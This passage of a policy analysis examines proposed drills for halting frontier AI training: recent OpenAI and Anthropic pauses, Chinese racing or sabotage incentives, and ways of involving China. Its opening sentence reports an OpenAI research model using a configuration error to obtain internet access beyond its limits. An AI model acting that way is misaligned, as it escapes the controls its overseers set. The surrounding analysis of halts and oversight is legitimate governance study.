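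In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The stop lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed that training was still stopped.

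Anthropic has delayed pre-training until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it wanted better security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

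Observers disagreed about whether rivals sped up in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggested the opposite. For September, NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that found ten leading Chinese companies had launched 16 models. By NDTV's own tally, the main American companies launched or updated at least ten to twelve.

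The September figures show that Chinese companies carried on, but not whether they sped up, because NDTV gives no count for earlier months and most of the models released in September must have been in training before OpenAI's pauses became public. A better test would compare how many chips rivals used for training before and after each pause, but companies don't publish that.

The pauses are also an imperfect substitute for a drill. They could show whether competitors exploit someone else's stop, but they gave competitors little reason to expect to be stopped soon themselves. They were also short, and nobody can plan a large training run in 11 days. Anthropic's delay is the best test of the three because competitors learned at the end of November that it would last into January, but in early December it is too soon to see a response.

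### Could Chinese laboratories sprint?

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis examines what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months, based on release dates. The true gap may be about two months wider, because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out.

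The next part of the analysis is about how far behind China would be if it couldn't learn from American models. Leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind the leader. The term includes distillation, stolen secrets, published techniques, and training data that gets cheaper a few months after the leaders have bought it.

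If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before releasing models might even widen it. Suppose the lead was seven months and American training stopped for six. If Chinese laboratories moved at half their usual speed during that time (the half is a guess), they would gain three months and the lead would shrink to four. At full speed, they would gain six months and the lead would shrink to one.

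These estimates weaken the case for a preemptive sprint, because a state that depends on copying can't easily get ahead by itself. China has few chips to spare, so its least demanding way to sprint might be to copy American models as hard as possible while they were still improving. ChinaTalk describes a campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, of 151 million exchanges with American models, concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. American companies could watch for a rise in such traffic after a drill, which would be an early sign of preemptive racing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

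The analysis notes that its estimates of how much drafting helps rest on limited evidence. They would also be out of date if Chinese laboratories got many more chips. thezvi is more confident than Amodei that the American lead is large enough to manage the risk from China. Even if both are right about the technology, Chinese leaders may misjudge their prospects and try to sprint anyway.

### Slowing the leader instead

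A laggard can also close the gap by sabotaging the leader. Delaying the leader by three months improves the laggard's relative position as much as advancing three months would, and it may take fewer resources. Because a halt would freeze positions, a laggard expecting one would be tempted to sabotage for the same reason it would be tempted to race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put sabotage at the centre of their plan for keeping the peace. They think no great power would let a rival bid for AI dominance. It would spy on the rival's project, then disrupt it with covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort attack its datacentres. If every government knew this, none would make the bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh read the threat of sabotage as a way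 of sustaining cooperation between the United States and China.

Critics doubt that deterrence by threat of sabotage would be stable. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas a saboteur has to act on an estimate of how far a secret project has got. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Wildeford, 2025) argues that states may be unable to see a rival's progress clearly or stop it reliably. A company that keeps copies of its model can restart after a cyberattack, and a government that loses a datacentre to a missile may well fire back.

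A halt drill would show a saboteur which points to attack, but it would also give states another way to stop a dangerous project, which might make them less inclined to attack one. If a run paused for a live drill failed to restart, the cause could be a technical fault or a rival's sabotage, and the organisers might accuse the wrong party. They could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand how to investigate a failed restart.

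An early baseline would deter a sprint but not sabotage, because it only cancels gains made after the baseline date. To remove the reward for sabotage, an agreement would have to let the victim make up the loss before the halt began. Any company that was running late could abuse that clause by claiming to have been sabotaged.

### Making a head start worth less

The strongest reply to the racing argument is that a drill can lower V as well as raise p. A state would race partly because it fears being the only one to stop. If a drill showed that inspectors would find a secret training run and that the rules would apply to every participant, a rival would have less reason to build a lead as insurance, and it would expect to keep less of what it gained from a crash effort.

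In the example with c at 8, suppose again that a drill raises p to 15%. Racing is still not worthwhile if the drill also lowers V from 100 to below about 53. A drill among allies, without inspectors or published rules, would probably raise p and leave V almost unchanged. A drill that included the rival and tested the inspections might be much less likely to start a race.

Under some conditions, a laggard might even do best to stop first. The LessWrong essay *pause from behind losing heroically* describes a race in which the winner either takes complete control of the world or builds an AI that kills everyone, and a longer pause makes the second outcome less likely. A laggard that would probably lose could stop and prove that it had stopped. The leader, with nobody close behind, might then slow down too. This depends on the laggard preferring a careful rival's victory to a small chance of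 its own, and few governments would admit that even if it were true.

How the halt would end also matters, since a head start is worth more if it will last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, and they mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but developers who were confident that nobody would renew the limit could spend the last months preparing to surge, much as the Soviet Union prepared its tests in 1961.

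Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre. This right to leave would make a freeze less permanent and so reduce V. It would also make the halt less dependable, because four months is most of China's present gap.

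Organisers who wanted to prevent a race would have to settle the baseline before the first drill, because the rules have to get stricter as a halt becomes more likely. With a 15% chance of a halt, a baseline that voided 60% of the gain was enough. If later drills or negotiations raised the chance to 30%, the baseline would have to void about 73% to keep racing from becoming worthwhile again, and if a halt were certain, more than 92%. No baseline is likely to void that much when the gains include what engineers have learned, so some racing would probably follow once the date of a real halt was public, as it did in the autumn of 1958.

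## How China's participation or absence changes the answer

An early baseline would deter a Chinese sprint only if Chinese leaders accepted its date. If Washington and its allies picked the date among themselves, Beijing would probably see the baseline as one more American limit on China's computing. China's view of the rest of a drill would also depend on whether it had helped design it, watched it as a guest or read about it in the news. Chinese officials' and scholars' responses to American ideas about AI limits since 2023 give some indication of how they would react to a drill.

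### How Beijing has read American proposals

In November 2023, in Woodside, California, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on the dangers of AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

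Sullivan was explaining why his initiative had disappointed him, so his remark is only indirect evidence of what the Chinese side thought. The two governments may also have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the American side ran them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. Chinese officials who came to discuss the whole relationship would have brought up export controls even if they suspected no trap.

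Still, they might understandably suspect one. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks with China while keeping its technological advantage. President Trump had just said much the same on 20 November, telling reporters that the two countries could build safeguards together for "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's name for AI, and that "Whoever wins SI wins". Amodei's pacing plan also fits Cui's description, since it would bring China into an agreement on condition that China did not take the lead.

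Asia Times (2026) reported in July that other Chinese commentators, along with state media, thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, so a halt drill could easily look to them like a sign of both fear and hostility.

The Biden administration did reach one understanding with China, in Peru in November 2024, on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Accounts of its scope differ. The Los Angeles Times describes a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. But *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports the view of Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University that a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic and that the two countries should agree on more detailed red lines. The understanding was possible partly because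 it was so general. It didn't require either government to stop anything it was known to be doing or to let in inspectors, both of which a live drill would require.

It would also help to know how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. In Roussel and colleagues' two-state model, a lagging state that fears this only moderately keeps racing while the leader pauses. Sullivan thinks talk of losing control seemed abstract to Chinese officials because they are less convinced than Americans that very general AI is coming. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that they were so indifferent. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that Beijing presents its lag as a choice.

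Official Chinese language has since moved closer to the American worry. In July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at a Shanghai AI conference to safety, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control. Speeches require little commitment, but these make it easier for Chinese officials to take part in a drill without appearing to give in to an American idea.

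### Chinese experts who favour limited cooperation

On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has come closest to proposing a drill. In May 2026, she called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and listed narrower steps, including "joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI-related risks". Her other examples were technical exchanges on safety testing, talks about terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. The exercise format she suggested would suit a tabletop exercise about a halt to training, though she did not propose practising one.

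In September, Xiao recommended that each government first name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later. She also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. But on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, Washington issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips. If a government organising a drill could not hold off new trade restrictions for a few weeks beforehand, it would have trouble persuading anyone in Beijing that the drill was friendly.

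Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets stricter terms. She supports mutual exchanges on incident reporting, testing and early warning, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. She warns that AI security should not become an excuse for restrictions on civilian AI, open models or cloud services. She also wants Global South countries to take part. By her standards, a drill with an American scenario and American thresholds would be unacceptable even if China took part, and one that practised closing cloud accounts would be worse.

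Cai's last condition conflicts with another Chinese view. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective framework for governing AI. A drill between those two countries would suit this view better than Cai's, which favours a drill with many countries.

None of these people speaks for the government, but they publish in a country where experts seldom stray far from official policy on such matters. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has similarly suggested that the two sides "check brakes before setting off". He probably meant safety checks in general, but the phrase would suit an organiser looking for a Chinese description of a halt drill.

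### An exercise about a dead pilot

American and Chinese experts have already held at least one joint tabletop exercise on AI, in unofficial (Track 2) talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (May 2024) describes the exercise, citing a former senior American official who took part and asked not to be named.

In the scenario, a weapon belonging to one of two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first country then has to convince the second that it never meant to attack and that an algorithm had gone wrong. The players soon saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this. A government could be believed only if it had worked on safety standards and openness beforehand.

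The American said this convinced the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, that they needed detail. The group then worked on definitions, testing standards and rules for investigating accidents. This is one American's account of what his Chinese colleagues learned, and the exercise was not about stopping training. Still, a halt could produce the same kind of argument. If chips in a Chinese datacentre started training two hours early because of a scheduling error, Chinese officials would have to prove to Washington that it was an error. A tabletop exercise could show both governments which records to keep as proof.

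Definitions took the group longer than expected. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the talks, recalled that Americans would say "system" where the Chinese said "platform", and that the two sides talked past each other until they wrote down their terms. To coordinate a halt, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a training run and whether a run that has been saved and paused counts as stopped.

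The unnamed official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and he did not mind. He wanted the Chinese government to know what the Americans thought, and an intelligence report would reach it faster. The organisers of a halt drill could take the same view of a tabletop exercise with invented companies, but not if the Chinese participants were watching a real training cluster.

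### The dialogue and the incident channel

Official talks lapsed after Geneva and resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold an AI dialogue. According to China's Ministry of Commerce (*商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, 2026), the first session took place during trade talks in the United States on 20–23 September, under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November.

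The two governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such events, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

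Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, expected the November round to take up three subjects:

1. how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
2. which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not
3. how to give China a full part in AI discussions and let more countries be heard

Bessent's list was broadly similar, and neither list includes stopping a training run. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

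The Shenzhen summit added little in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those were, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

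The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, a date that both sides had confirmed according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a result, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. (A postponement would not mean much by itself, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.)

The two countries have agreed to have a channel but may not yet have one that works. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". A sensible first rehearsal would be to send a practice message about an invented incident and time the reply. That would teach officials something useful with little risk of alarming anyone.

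The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a trade dispute could disrupt it. The current truce on tariffs and export restrictions runs out on 10 January 2027. For now, Beijing seems to want calm. It answered the November chip rules with a warning of possible countermeasures, then extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals a few days before it had to, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Xi also has reason to avoid a quarrel before a major party congress in 2027. A drill in December or early January would take place while both governments were bargaining over the truce, and Chinese officials would probably treat it as part of the bargaining.

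### Five arrangements

The organisers could involve China in a drill to different degrees. At a minimum, the United States and its allies hold a drill by themselves, and China learns of it from the press. They could also give Beijing several weeks' notice of the scope, hours and finishing time, or invite Chinese officials to observe while China stops no training of its own. In parallel national drills, each country stops some training at home, under its own orders, and the two exchange reports afterwards. In a joint drill, both follow one plan, stop at the same hour and admit each other's inspectors.

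The table compares them on the assumption that the participants stop only their own training runs.

| Arrangement | What it signals | What it reveals | Effect on racing | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies only | Some restraint, but also a bloc getting organised | How well the allies coordinate, as far as outsiders can see | A halt looks likelier, and China has no new reason to trust it | Beijing officials who dislike closed clubs; Washington officials who see a pointless delay |
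| Allies, with notice to China | The same, and a plan that China can compare with events | The hours and limits of the drill | Slightly less alarm, because China knows when it should end | Washington hawks who want to tell China nothing; Beijing officials who want consultation |
| China as observer | Openness, but on the hosts' terms | The hosts' procedures, and nothing about China's | China worries less about American cheating; the hosts learn nothing about Chinese cheating | Washington security agencies; Beijing officials unwilling to endorse someone else's rules |
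| Parallel drills, exchanged reports | Equal standing and modest restraint | What each government chooses to report | Some reassurance if the other side can check the reports | Sceptics in both capitals who expect false reports |
| Joint drill | Serious intent on both sides | The most, in both directions | A halt looks much likelier, but a head start may be worth less | Security agencies and companies in both countries; American allies left outside |

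The last row looks contradictory because a joint drill would push the two parts of the racing formula in opposite directions. In the earlier example, racing was worthwhile after a drill because the chance of a freeze (15%) times the value of a better position (100) exceeded the cost of 8. An allies-only drill might have that effect. A joint drill might raise the chance to 20%, since a halt that both countries have practised is easier to imagine. But if it also convinced China that the inspections worked and the terms would be fair, the value might fall to 35, and the result would be 7, which is less than the cost. With these invented figures, the joint drill would make a halt look most likely and also give China less reason to race. This works only if the value falls from 100 to below 40, which is a large drop for one exercise to produce.

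Giving China advance notice of a drill would take the organisers almost no effort, so it is hard to see a good argument against it. The main objection would come from American officials who thought China could use the notice to time an attack on a cluster or to press ahead with its own training. A one-day drill would give China no time to press ahead, and the organisers could reduce the risk of an attack by announcing only a two-week period in which the drill would fall and not naming the sites.

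Having China observe a rehearsal is a bigger step than it looks, and less attractive to China than Americans might suppose. By attending, Chinese officials would endorse a procedure that others had written. The hosts could also withdraw the invitation, as happened with RIMPAC. The hosts, for their part, would open their own sites to China without seeing any Chinese sites.

Parallel drills fit best with what Chinese experts have asked for. They might work like this:

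1. Technical experts from both countries agree on what counts as a training run, a stop and a restart.
2. Each government holds its own drill within the same month.
3. The two exchange reports that say how many chips stopped, when they stopped, what went wrong and when the runs restarted.
4. Each side compares the other's report with what its satellites saw of heat and power use.

Under this arrangement, no foreign inspector enters a datacentre, and neither government takes orders from the other. But a report can be false, and satellites could not show whether the developer had moved its work elsewhere. If the first exchange went well, each side could invite the other to visit one site in the next round, making the arrangement more like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

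The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an equal sacrifice, because the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If each country stopped 100,000 chips of the same kind, China would give up a share of its capacity 16 times larger than America's. If they stopped equal shares instead, China would stop only 6,250 chips for every 100,000 American ones, and members of Congress would ask why America was giving up 16 times as much. Equal shares seem fairer for a short drill, since both countries would lose the same amount of time, but the argument would be much more bitter in a real halt.

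Any arrangement that included China would meet resistance in Washington. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Talks have since begun, but Trump still opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Some in Congress want much more, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Some critics might therefore attack a short drill for conceding too much, and others might dismiss it as an empty gesture.

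Chinese officials also know that American agencies disagree. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told the Hindustan Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. If one department invited China to a drill while another tightened chip rules, Beijing would wait to see which one the president supported.

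### Taking part for the wrong reasons

A drill that includes China is not necessarily better than one that doesn't, because China could join to learn how the American side carries out a halt. That would help it protect itself against a forced halt or cheat on an agreed one. Americans would have the same opportunity in China. If both countries limited the drill to their own training runs, Chinese visitors would at least learn little about how the United States and its allies might cut off the supply of chips.

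China could also take part without intending to comply with a real halt. Whether its participation means anything depends on how hard the drill would be for a government that planned to cheat. Imagine that Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that China would keep to a halt, and consider two invitations:

| Invitation | Sincere China would accept | Insincere China would accept | Washington's belief if China accepts | Washington's belief if China refuses |
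|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Live drill with inspectors who choose the sites | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |

The figures in the table are invented. As with the organisers' own signals, China's acceptance is strong evidence of sincerity only when it accepts something demanding. But even a sincere China would often refuse intrusive inspections, because it too has secrets and does not trust American inspectors, so American officials would be wrong to treat a refusal as proof of bad faith. In the second row, a refusal of inspections lowers their confidence in China's sincerity from 40% to 27%, about as much as a refusal of the tabletop exercise would.

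China might use a drill to seek concessions, asking before each stage what Washington would give in return. Its delegation to the Geneva meeting used the time to talk about export controls. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing stresses that it is behind and wins concessions. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Obama, which led to agreements that Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. Chinese officials would no doubt describe those negotiations differently, but Washington's belief could affect what an administration would offer.

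Even sincere Chinese participation could unsettle American allies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the chip supply, and a drill between only the United States and China would rehearse decisions that could close their factories. Trump has described the two countries as the only leading players in AI, which must worry governments that expect to be consulted. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also starts with a council of just those two. If allied governments feared a private bargain, they might be less willing to enforce chip controls, or might try to build their own computing capacity outside any halt. The organisers could lower this risk by briefing allies first and inviting a few to observe, and the observers would partly meet Cai's demand for wider participation.

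### What an absent China would see

If the participants in an allies-only drill stop only their own training, China loses nothing during the drill and gains a day on its competitors. It does not have to accept foreign thresholds or admit foreign inspectors. Allies-only drills have a bad reputation because they resemble the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members wrote their principles before China could comment, but that initiative practised stopping other countries' cargo. A government that regards American proposals as traps could well be more alarmed by an invitation to join than by news that the Americans had paused their own training.

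If China stayed out of the drill, an order to stop every large training run in the participating countries could still stop Chinese runs, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing to come from overseas datacentres by the end of 2027. To Beijing, such an order would look like a rehearsal for an embargo, especially just after Washington had restricted remote access to chips. For a short drill, the simplest solution is to cover only companies based in the participating countries and say so in the notice. A real halt could not exempt foreign customers so easily, because companies that wanted to keep training would become foreign customers to avoid it.

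A drill without China would still leave the most important question unanswered, which is whether a halt would work in China. If a unilateral American pause gains only about six months before a Chinese company catches up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a halt without China cannot last. Allies could perfect every American, Japanese and British procedure without learning whether inspectors would get into a datacentre in Inner Mongolia. They would also get used to rules that China had not helped to write. After three or four such drills, joining would require China to accept the existing rules in full, which it declined to do with the Proliferation Security Initiative.

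The allies should probably limit how many drills they hold without China. One small exercise, with notice to Beijing and a published promise that it covers only the participants' own chips, would probably do little harm. American officials could also use it as an example when proposing parallel drills to Chinese officials. A series of allied drills would do harm if it became the standing arrangement.

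Some American experts doubt that much more is possible now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argues that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little wish to accept limits. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. If he is right, exchanging notices over the incident channel would already be an achievement, and a joint live drill would be years away.

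### If China led the drill

American officials who find Chinese suspicion unreasonable could imagine the same drill with the roles reversed. China already has a possible host in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which has since launched in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi proposed the organisation at a summit in South Korea in November 2025 to set rules for AI. Washington had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Xiao says some in American policy circles took the organisation as China's answer to the American-led Pax Silica. China also announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South.

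Suppose the Shanghai organisation announced a live drill for March 2027. Chinese companies would stop their largest training runs for 24 hours, officials from the partner countries would watch, and the United States could send an observer. The announcement would describe the drill as a service to humanity.

American officials would probably suspect propaganda first, because Chinese laboratories have so much less computing power that they would give up few chip-hours, and China would gain most from a freeze that held the Americans back. Some officials would then suspect deception. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes American doubts about whether China's stated focus on practical applications hides a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere". Officials with such doubts would ask what was still running there while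 China showed idle chips in Shanghai. If the exercise also included a day on which China withheld refined rare earths from countries outside the organisation, officials in Washington would not regard it as a drill.

Very few American officials would conclude from this that China was sincere. Washington might still send an observer to collect information. It would object to the Chinese threshold, ask why the partner countries had no frontier laboratories to stop, and warn allies against giving the organisation legitimacy. Beijing could then complain that only a reckless country would refuse to practise safety.

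To reassure American officials about a drill it led, China would have to let American inspectors choose which datacentres to visit, accept a date chosen by the United States, keep rare earths out of the drill and offer to write the next scenario together. A Chinese official would want roughly the same terms from an American-led drill, so American organisers could test their invitation on colleagues in Washington, with the countries' names switched, before sending it to Beijing.
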